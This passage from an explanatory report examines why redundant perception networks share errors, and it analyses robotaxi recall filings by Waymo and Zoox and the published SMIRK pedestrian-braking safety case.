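Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. On the images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. On the least certain eighth of the images, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. A system that requests help only when its networks are unsure would therefore miss many of their shared errors.

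Wrong labels may account for some of these confident, shared errors. If an annotator has labeled a clear "g" as a "q", two good networks will both read "g" and count as wrong. Such labels can badly distort an estimate of joint misses. Suppose 30 of 10,000 labels mark a pedestrian where there is none. Two detectors with otherwise independent errors and total miss rates of 1 percent would appear to miss about 30 pedestrians jointly, nearly the same number as with a true correlation of 0.3. People should inspect the joint misses before calculating a correlation from them.

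Some images are also ambiguous. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 skin images that every model in the study misclassified. If each image had been equally likely to cause an error, the models would have shared between zero and three such images. The researchers then used dermatologists' assessments of the difficult images to find out whether the images or the networks caused the errors. Testers could likewise show the pedestrians that all the networks missed to people who have not seen the labels.

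### Training networks to make different mistakes

Since separate training did not produce independent errors, Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the training process. Suppose network 1 wrongly reads an "e" as a "c". The penalty for network 2 is then

−log(1 − probability that network 2 gives to "c").

The penalty is about 0.1 if network 2 gives "c" a probability of 0.1, and 2.3 if it gives "c" a probability of 0.9. The same rule applies in the other direction. A weight, λ, sets how much this penalty counts relative to the usual goal of answering correctly.

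With a small weight of λ = 7.5, the correlation between two letter classifiers fell from about 0.7 to 0.5, and the accuracy of their combined answer rose by almost 1 percentage point from 93.5 percent. At λ = 200, the correlation dropped below 0.3, but apparently because the networks made additional errors, as their average accuracy fell from over 91 percent to about 72 percent.

The gap between theory and measurement was much larger with five networks. Five ordinary networks, trained separately, were each right on about 91 percent of the letters. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 6 images in a million, but they were all wrong on about 4 in 100. At least three of the five were right on 92 percent of images, which is hardly better than one network, whereas independent errors would give more than 99 percent. (The paper's table lists the theoretical value as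 96 percent, which does not follow from the paper's formula.) At best, the penalty reduced the share of images that all five got wrong from about 4 percent to 3 percent. At the highest weight in the table, one network was still 91 percent accurate, but the accuracy of the other four ranged from 39 to 73 percent.

The researchers also tried penalizing the correlation itself. This produced negative correlations, so the networks tended to fail on different images, but it improved the group's results even less.

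### Different views and different sensors

Any flaw in an image affects every network that receives it, so adding a second sensor seems a better way to make two networks' errors independent. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simplified version of this idea with 3D-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits converted into three-dimensional shapes. They rotated each digit to five angles, flattened each view into a two-dimensional image, and gave each of five networks the images from a different angle.

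The average correlation fell to 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw the same letters. The individual networks were right on 70 to 82 percent of the digits, and on 97 percent of the digits at least one network was right. All five failed on the remaining 3 percent, whereas independent errors would have made them all fail on only about 0.09 percent. The penalty for shared mistakes gave no further benefit here. The researchers call their results preliminary and note that views of a digit are much more alike than camera and radar data.

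Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on real sensor data from the same street scenes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The table shows how often both missed an object, along with the rate expected if their misses were independent and the correlation between their misses, both calculated from the paper's counts.

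| Objects | Both missed | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Up to 10 m away | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Distance explains part of the overall correlation, because faraway objects cover few pixels and return few laser points. But the errors are still correlated within each distance band, and more strongly at long range.

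The miss rates look alarming partly because the scoring is strict. An object counted as found only if the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, had an intersection over union above 0.3. For a pedestrian's box 70 cm square, a shift of about 38 cm is enough to fail. A camera often misjudges distance by more than that, and a car might still brake for a pedestrian detected in slightly the wrong place. The correlations also depend on which two detectors were compared, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels in general depend on the detectors used.

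Physically different sensors can also share weaknesses in their software. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes fail to separate stationary objects from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds delayed data and calibration faults. If the car stores the wrong position for one sensor, that sensor's detections will not line up with those of the others, even though every sensor appears to work normally. Testing each detector separately on perfectly aligned recordings would not reveal this misalignment.

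### Why redundancy saves less testing than it promises

Developers would like to test two detectors separately and multiply their miss rates, because this would take far less test data than testing them together. Suppose they must show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.01 percent of pedestrians are missed by both detectors. Testing the detectors together takes about 30,000 pedestrians without a joint miss. If the misses are independent, developers only need to show that each detector misses at most 1 percent of pedestrians. That takes about 370 pedestrians per detector without a miss, or 740 altogether.

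At a correlation of 0.3, two detectors at this limit would jointly miss 0.31 percent of pedestrians, which is 31 times the target. Meeting the target would require a miss rate of about 0.033 percent from each detector. Showing this would take about 11,000 pedestrians per detector, or 22,000 in total, which is not much below the 30,000 in the direct test.

Proving that the correlation is low enough also takes a lot of data. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is below 0.01 requires about 27,000 pedestrians. Gottschalk and colleagues show that, in general, proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

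They also apply the argument to fatal accidents. By their most favorable estimate, directly proving that a perception system is clearly safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labeled frames. Using two networks whose errors are independent would cut this to 52 million. An error correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion, and the lowest correlations in the experiments would reduce the 1.5 trillion by at most a factor of ten.

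A second detector may still prevent many accidents, but multiplying the two detectors' miss rates to estimate how often both fail requires evidence of independence that developers seldom have. Developers can avoid assuming independence by counting how often both detectors miss the same object in a common test set.

### Errors that change with the training seed

The Wuppertal networks shared most, but not all, of their errors. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the kind of errors that separately trained networks don't share. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under other conditions. The random seed for training then determines which of these networks the engineers get.

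The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same pretrained weights, so these copies differed only in the final stage of training. They tested both groups on ordinary photographs, artificially degraded versions, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points.

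| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

With a spread of 2.4 points on pixelated images, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, although their ordinary scores were nearly identical. Those ordinary scores barely predicted which copies would do well on the degraded images, and a good result on one kind of degradation did not reliably predict a good result on another. Engineers who train several networks and keep the one with the highest average score are therefore choosing its behavior in fog or blur more or less at random.

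D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test images. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera. Ten skin classifiers also appeared to vary more on one skin type than chance would explain, but the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

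The same ImageNet figures show that these copies are often wrong on the same photographs. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16 percent of ordinary photographs, so exactly one of them was right on at most 16 percent. Each was wrong on 24.1 percent, so each was wrong alone on at most 8 percent, and both were wrong on at least 16.1 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 5.8 percent. The correlation between their errors is therefore at least 0.56. The same reasoning gives at least 0.73 for BiT, perhaps partly because its copies share pretrained weights.

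*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports shared errors between image classifiers, though they were less widespread than between language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models agree on wrong answers more often if they are accurate or come from the same developer. If the same holds for pedestrian detectors, redundancy will help less than expected as individual detectors improve, but this needs testing.

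The content of wrong answers can help identify a common cause. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on following a path through an image and listing eight colors in order. Such models often choose words partly at random, so the researchers ran each one three times. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that this much agreement is unlikely to be chance. Similarly, if two classifiers both label a minivan a snowplow, their errors are more likely to share a cause than if they give different wrong labels.

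### One network on five phones

A fixed network can also give different answers on different devices, usually because it receives different images. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a dark room. The phones photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles, and the researchers ran one classifier, MobileNetV2, on all the photographs.

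The classifier's accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59 and 64 percent. But it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's for 14 to 17 percent of the pictures. Even two photographs taken about a second apart by the same untouched phone could produce different answers ("bubble" and "water bottle").

The researchers then varied one stage at a time:

| Stage varied | Images with both right and wrong answers |
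|---|---|
| JPEG compression at three quality levels | 7.6% |
| Four file formats | 9.7% |
| Two programs that convert raw camera data into images | 14.1% |
| Five phones with different processors, same JPEG files | 0.64% |
| Five phones with different processors, same PNG files | 0% |

The 0.64 percent apparently came from differences in JPEG decoding, since two of the phones produced slightly different pixels. With PNG files, which lose no information, the answers were the same on all five phones. The stages had different numbers of alternatives, so their percentages can't be added or strictly ranked, but image processing clearly mattered far more than the processor.

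Training can reduce this sensitivity. Cidon and colleagues trained the classifier to treat matching Samsung and iPhone photographs alike. The disagreement between the two phones was then 3.9 percent, compared with 7.2 percent after ordinary additional training. This suggests that a carmaker changing camera suppliers could first train its network on paired images from the old and new cameras.

### What to retest after a change

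Cidon and colleagues ran the same app on every phone, so their result is little evidence about networks that engineers convert separately for each chip. Two steps in that conversion can alter the output. The first is reducing numerical precision, often by replacing a network's 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones to make it faster. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding the final confidence value can move it by up to 0.002, and rounding in earlier layers can move it further. These shifts may push a borderline detection below the threshold.

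The second step is compilation, where a program translates the network into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler may merge operations or add numbers in a different order. This usually changes the output very little, but a compiler fault can cause large errors. If the output changes after either step, the training is not necessarily at fault, and retraining may not fix the problem.

| Change | What it can affect | What to test again |
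|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Behavior in rare or degraded conditions, often with no change in the average | Every slice and stress test, including those the old network passed |
| Training data or architecture | Any behavior | The full test set, plus slices that the new data may have made rarer |
| Camera, image processing or compression | The images the network receives | New recordings of the same scenes through the new equipment |
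| Numerical precision | Mainly borderline detections | Saved images on the old and new versions, object by object, then any slice where they differ |
| Compiler, driver or processor | Usually very little | Saved images on the actual chip, with an explanation for every changed detection |

Saved images are useful for the last two changes because the network's input stays the same. They can't show the effect of a new camera, since they were taken with the old one.

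Engineers need several newly trained networks to find out whether an error comes from the training process or from one set of weights. Suppose a network misses people pushing bicycles, and five new copies trained with different seeds all miss them too. If only half of all such copies had this weakness, all five would have it about 3 percent of the time. By the same calculation as for the braking trials, at least 55 percent of copies probably share the weakness (0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55). The original network doesn't count toward the five, because its failure prompted the test. If only one of the five copies has the weakness, choosing another copy may solve the immediate problem, but the next update could bring it back.

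Comparing two versions object by object also reveals changes that don't show up in the average. Suppose the old and new networks each miss 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 400 that both miss. The new network then detects 100 pedestrians that the old one missed and misses 100 that the old one detected, so the miss rate stays at 5 percent. If 60 of the 100 newly missed pedestrians are carrying umbrellas, but only 200 of the 10,000 are, the update has introduced a systematic error.

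## Robotaxi recalls and faults shared by a whole fleet

A software update usually reaches every driverless car in a robotaxi fleet within weeks, along with any weakness it introduces. If testing misses the weakness, the company learns of it from incidents on the road and has to trace them back to the fault. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect files a recall report with NHTSA, known as a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it. Robotaxi recalls seldom require a workshop visit, because the operator owns the cars and can update the software itself.

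Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, and Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, filed the four recalls in the table between December 2025 and July 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Condition | Incidents | Stated cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | Bus with red lights flashing or stop arm out | 12 citations | Changed predictions led the car to move out of the bus's way | Software update, November 2025 |
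| Waymo, floods | 3,791 | Flooded lane on a higher-speed road | 1 | None given; the car detected water and slowed | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Waymo, construction | 3,871 | Freeway construction zone | 13 | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognize the zone | Software and operational changes, June 2026 |
| Zoox, smoke | 105 | Heavy smoke, especially at emergency scenes | 1 | Software may not detect and respond to smoke | Software update, July 2026 |

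The form has a field for describing the cause, and both companies left it blank every time. The causes in the table come from other parts of the form.

### Why every vehicle counts as defective

In all four filings, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Every copy of a software release is the same, so if one car has the fault, all the cars running that release have it. A manufacturer recalling cars over a bad weld might estimate that only 2 percent have the defect, because welds vary from car to car. Waymo could also count the affected cars exactly, since it owns them and knows what software each one runs. For the construction recall, it counted only cars capable of driving on freeways without a driver.

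A fault present in 100 percent of the cars can still be rare on the road. When NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behavior around school buses in October 2025, the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect fell within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer later put the number of school bus encounters at "thousands" a week. If there were 2,000 a week that autumn, about 1 encounter in 1,200 led to a citation. The true failure rate was higher, because not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

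Shared software also makes incidents cluster. Of the 13 construction-zone incidents, one happened on April 11, 2026, five on April 19, and seven on May 18. If the cars on each day encountered the same signs or cones, the 13 incidents may amount to only three independent observations, though each was still a separate danger to the people working there.

### Detection or decision

The software in a robotaxi typically works in stages. Perception networks identify what is around the car, other software predicts how road users will move, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. When a car drives into a closed lane, an onlooker can't tell which stage failed. The same is true of the cars on the IIHS track.

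Waymo's account of the flood in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) suggests that the planner was at fault. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but hurt nobody. The software may still have misjudged the depth, which would be a perception error, but detecting water that might be impassable seems reason enough to stop.

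Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" but does not explain why. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the planner may have favored driving on.

On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places where they were likely to encounter flooded, higher-speed roads. This interim remedy narrows the ODD without repairing any component, so it does not show which one failed. NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. The interim restrictions were apparently not enough, because a month after the flood Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas over extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

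Of the four recalls, Zoox's is the best evidence of a perception fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company states that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car entered a fire scene hidden by smoke, with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote worker guided it back out. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas.

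Even this account does not establish that a perception network missed the smoke. "Detect and respond" covers more than one stage of the software, and Zoox describes its update as enhancing an "existing capability" to do both. The car braked hard, so it did react to something, though late. A camera network can't find a fire engine behind thick smoke, so at that point it could only have erred by failing to report the smoke itself. Whether that was an error depends on what output the engineers expected, and Zoox does not state whether it had trained a network to report smoke.

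Zoox looked for similar events and found none, but it doesn't say how many times its cars had encountered heavy smoke. If this was the only time, the failure rate could be anything above 5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If the cars had already driven safely around heavy smoke fifty times, the failure probably required another condition as well, such as the missing cones.

The construction recall falls between the other two. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. In the six Phoenix incidents, the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", which suggests a perception fault, though a network may have detected a sign that later software failed to connect with the ramp. Waymo leaves both explanations open for the seven San Francisco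 Bay Area incidents, in which the cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane.

A passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May recalled seeing signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. His account, in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, suggests that the warnings were visible to the car's cameras, but he could not know whether the perception network recognized them.

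Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved the handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Making all these changes at once was sensible for safety, but even if the incidents had stopped, the road record would not have shown which change was responsible.

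### The school bus update and the incidents after it

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers Waymo's school bus recall, gives the clearest explanation of a cause. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

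A car that had stopped for the bus had evidently detected it. The fault came from the combination of an old feature and new predictions, and testing either one alone might not have revealed it. Waymo corrected all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over getting out of the way. In December, Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

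The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. Blad reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's opening document, reports that NHTSA found "a majority" of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the update. The agency now wants to find out what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens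 probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query was still open on November 20, and it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the correction, and about four months passed between then and the last citations in March. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 12 in the next four, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to three. NHTSA treats the actual counts as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

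The later incidents may also have had other causes. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes these details from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA.

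A person made the final mistake in Austin, but the car might not have needed human input if its software had recognized the signals with confidence. November's correction could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident. Other causes may also have existed before the August release. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine illegal passes since May 2025. Waymo says the fault it described appeared only with the August release, so that fault can't have caused any earlier passes.

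Waymo's claim of no citations since March would be fairly strong evidence of improvement if police and schools had watched for violations as closely as before. At 2,000 encounters a week, roughly twenty school weeks would give 40,000 encounters, and the earlier rate of about 1 citation per 1,200 encounters would have produced about 33 citations. But the recall query concerns the remedy Waymo installed in November 2025, and the good record since March may reflect later software changes, if Waymo made any.

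### Closed lanes after the construction update

Waymo had installed the construction update in all its driverless cars by June 29, 2026, and resumed public freeway rides a month later. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV cited three robotaxis that had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic in San Francisco. According to CBS News, the DMV said these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

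Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and filed a new recall over closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists 11 incidents, eight between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. The 13 incidents in the spring also occurred over five to six weeks. Judged by these counts, the June update made little difference, but the counts are weak evidence without the number of freeway miles the cars drove and closures they encountered. The fleet had grown, with 4,488 vehicles in the new recall, and a car may enter a closed lane for reasons unrelated to construction.

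Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It also recalled its cars that day for another fault. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but moved forward into a collision after passing traffic hid the officer. No network can detect a hidden officer, so it is more likely that the software did not retain the instruction to stop.

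### Tests before and after an update

Engineers could have examined the school bus fault by replaying sensor recordings of the 12 cited encounters on the software release in use before August 20, the recalled release and the corrected one. If Waymo's explanation is correct, the car should drive on under the recalled release and stay stopped under the other two. If the car stayed stopped in some replays of the recalled release, either the replay is missing something that contributed to the failure, or the failure does not happen every time.

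Replay suits this fault because a waiting car does not change its own view, so the recorded images stay valid up to the point where the original car drove on.

Passing the original 12 encounters would show only that the correction works on the cases it was written for. Engineers would also need to test it on new encounters, but ordinary school bus encounters would be an inefficient source. If the failure rate was 1 in 1,200, showing with 95 percent confidence that it had dropped below 1 in 12,000 would take about 36,000 encounters without a failure. It would be more efficient to collect or simulate encounters in which the car appears to be blocking the bus. If the recalled release failed in 40 percent of these, 59 new ones without a failure would show with the same confidence that the corrected release fails in fewer than 5 percent.

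The same arithmetic applies to testing the August release before Waymo installed it. Retesting after any software change is sound practice, but a set of 1,000 ordinary school bus encounters would have had a 43 percent chance of containing no failures. A much smaller set of encounters, chosen because a waiting car might obstruct the bus, could have revealed the fault.

Engineers could test the planner with correct information to find out whether perception, planning or both caused the construction incidents. People would mark the signs, cones and closed lanes in each recording, and engineers would give the planner these labels in place of the network's output. If the car still entered the closed lane, the planner would be at fault even with correct information. If it stayed out, missing or wrong information would have contributed to the original failure.

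Engineers could also run each recording with only the improved recognition, and again with only the new priorities. Suppose better recognition alone kept the Phoenix cars out, while the Bay Area cars also needed the new priorities. The recall would then have covered two faults, and each would need its own test before the next release. This method works only if engineers can separate the software into stages, which may not be possible with a single network running from sensors to steering.

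The January incident in Austin warrants another test, because the remote assistant was part of the system that failed. Waymo could show its assistants recordings of buses, some with active signals and some without, and measure how often they answer correctly and how long they take. It could also run the perception network on the same recordings to measure how often the network recognizes the signals without help.

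### What the public records leave out

Waymo has publicly described its tests of the November 2025 correction only with the phrase "following successful validation". It did not disclose how many encounters it tested, how it chose them, what counted as a pass or how the old software performed. It also did not disclose whether it tested with recordings, in a simulator or on a track like the one at IIHS. The flood filing describes no tests. In the construction and smoke filings, Waymo and Zoox list what they changed but give no evidence that the changes worked.

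NHTSA wrote to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to establish the scope of the school bus problem and find similar incidents, so the agency may know much more than the public does. The public can't tell from the filings whether the later incidents happened because the remedy never worked, because it worked on too narrow a set of scenes, or because there was a different fault.

Companies could answer much of this with a short table in each recall report. The table would list the software versions, the number of test scenes that met the triggering condition, the rule for passing, and the failures before and after the update. It would report scenes used to develop the remedy separately from new ones. Companies could publish this without releasing their recordings or code.

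## A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

A Swedish research project published its tests of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator, whereas Waymo and Zoox installed their software updates without publishing the tests behind them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) describes SMIRK's complete safety case, and the project released the code, the trained network, the test reports and 185 GB of labeled images. Outsiders can follow the argument from the claim about the car down to the individual test results and check whether the results support it.

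SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead of the car. If the car and an object are less than four seconds from colliding, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small object detector trained to find pedestrians. If YOLOv5s finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the detected figure resembles those in the training data. A few rules then exclude physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

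The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### From the claim to the requirements

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS has six stages (scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) and requires 34 documents. The safety case's top claim is that SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component, which includes both networks, meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The argument has two branches, which cover how the team developed the component and how it performs once installed in the simulated car.

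The requirements start from a system-wide rule that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The rule addresses two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may die, although the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK brakes for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver has almost no chance to intervene. The detection component must therefore identify pedestrians whenever a collision is less than four seconds away and reject objects unlike those in its training data.

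The team then set numerical limits, such as missing at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 meters. They took most of these limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection and checked that they were workable for SMIRK, but did not derive them from a tolerable number of accidents. This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because a component can meet the 7 percent limit without anyone having shown that 7 percent is safe.

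### The data and the slices

The four categories of data requirements are relevance to the ODD, coverage of its full range, balance across different kinds of people, and accurate labels. For example, the data must include pedestrians from 10 to 100 meters away, and each bounding box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10 percent too large in any dimension.

The simulator, Pro-SiVIC, offered eight pedestrian figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure moved through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, direction and distance. Five geometric shapes, with 20 scenarios each, served as objects the car should not brake for.

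The developers trained the detector on figures of two men and a woman, and tested it on another man and woman. Engineers from a different company then ran the final verification on figures that had not been used in development: a businesswoman, the child and the construction worker, along with a cube and a pyramid. This tests whether the results recur with new people, but only with three of them.

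The engineers scored the detector on the full set of 208,884 images and on eight slices of it: pedestrians who were near, far, running, walking or "occluded", and men, women and children. They chose the slices because of known technical difficulties or concerns about fairness. "Occluded" here means only that the pedestrian's bounding box touches the edge of the image, since the empty landscape has nothing for a pedestrian to stand behind.

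### The results, and two requirements that cause trouble

The table gives the verification results for the pedestrian detector alone and in combination with the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
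| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as scored | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also met its requirements for position (a largest error of 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm) and speed.

The pedestrian detector alone made too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this problem but also rejected many real pedestrians, and misses within 50 meters rose from 165 to 2,927.

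Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but this depends on how one reads the last row of the table. The written requirement is that in 99 percent of five-frame sequences, the component misses the pedestrian in no more than one frame. This allows 1 percent of sequences to fail, but the engineers used a limit of 3 percent. The component failed in 2.3 percent of sequences, which is within the engineers' limit but does not meet the requirement as written. Neither version of SMIRK therefore meets all four requirements in the table.

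The overall false-detection rate is also misleadingly low, because only 0.5 percent of the verification images show the cube or the pyramid. In those roughly 1,000 images, the detector alone made 456 false detections, mistaking a shape for a pedestrian nearly half the time. The risk of ghost braking depends on how often the detector is wrong when a harmless object is in the car's path, and an average over thousands of pictures of pedestrians doesn't measure that.

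### A construction worker whom the average hides

The anomaly detector rejected every shape, so SMIRK's protection against ghost braking depends on it. The published counts also show which pedestrians it rejected. Each pedestrian appears in about 67,500 images.

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

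The worker accounts for 92 percent of the additional misses, all of which occurred within 50 meters. Borg and colleagues examined the child most closely because that slice had the most errors, but 4,035 of the child's misses occurred more than 80 meters away, outside the range of the numerical requirements. Within 50 meters, SMIRK missed the child in 0.8 percent of images.

The paper does not report the worker's miss rate within 50 meters, but it can be estimated. Subtracting the other two figures' misses from the total leaves about 2,600 for the worker. All three figures moved through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about 30,600 of the images at that range. His miss rate would then be about 8.5 percent, above the 7 percent limit. The average of 3.2 percent meets the limit only because the detector missed the other two figures much less often.

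This is a systematic error by the definition used here, at least in these images. Without the separate verification data, it would probably have gone unnoticed, because the anomaly detector added only 21 misses on the earlier test figures. The worker's clothes may look too different from the suits and casual clothes in the training data. Putting the same figure in a suit, or one of the other men in work clothes, would test this.

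A failure affects the average less when the slice is smaller, as with the snow-covered stop signs. Images with a pedestrian at the edge make up about 1 percent of SMIRK's images of pedestrians within 50 meters. The complete component missed 22 percent of these pedestrians, but that added only about a quarter of a percentage point to the average miss rate. A claim such as "SMIRK identifies pedestrians whatever their appearance" therefore needs a limit on errors in each slice, and enough independent tests of each slice to check it.

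### Braking tests in the simulated car

The image tests used a parked car, so the team also tested the whole system with the car moving. Combining every type of pedestrian, position, direction and speed would have given 2,430 scenarios. The engineers chose 25 that were meant to include every pair of values at least once, added 13 scenarios with shapes, and ran all 38 again with each numerical value changed at random by up to 10 percent.

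SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios. The other two still counted as passes because the rule required only that the car start to brake. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a woman ran toward the car from 20 meters away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her.

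That second result deserves a closer look, but an engineer who saw only "pass" would have no reason to give it one. The car and the woman were closing at about 19 m/s, roughly a second from impact. Braking at 8 m/s² for a full second would have halved the car's speed of 16 m/s, but it slowed by only 0.01 m/s. The log shows no delay in the braking signal, so the fault may lie in the brakes, the scenario or the recorded times. None of these would be a perception error.

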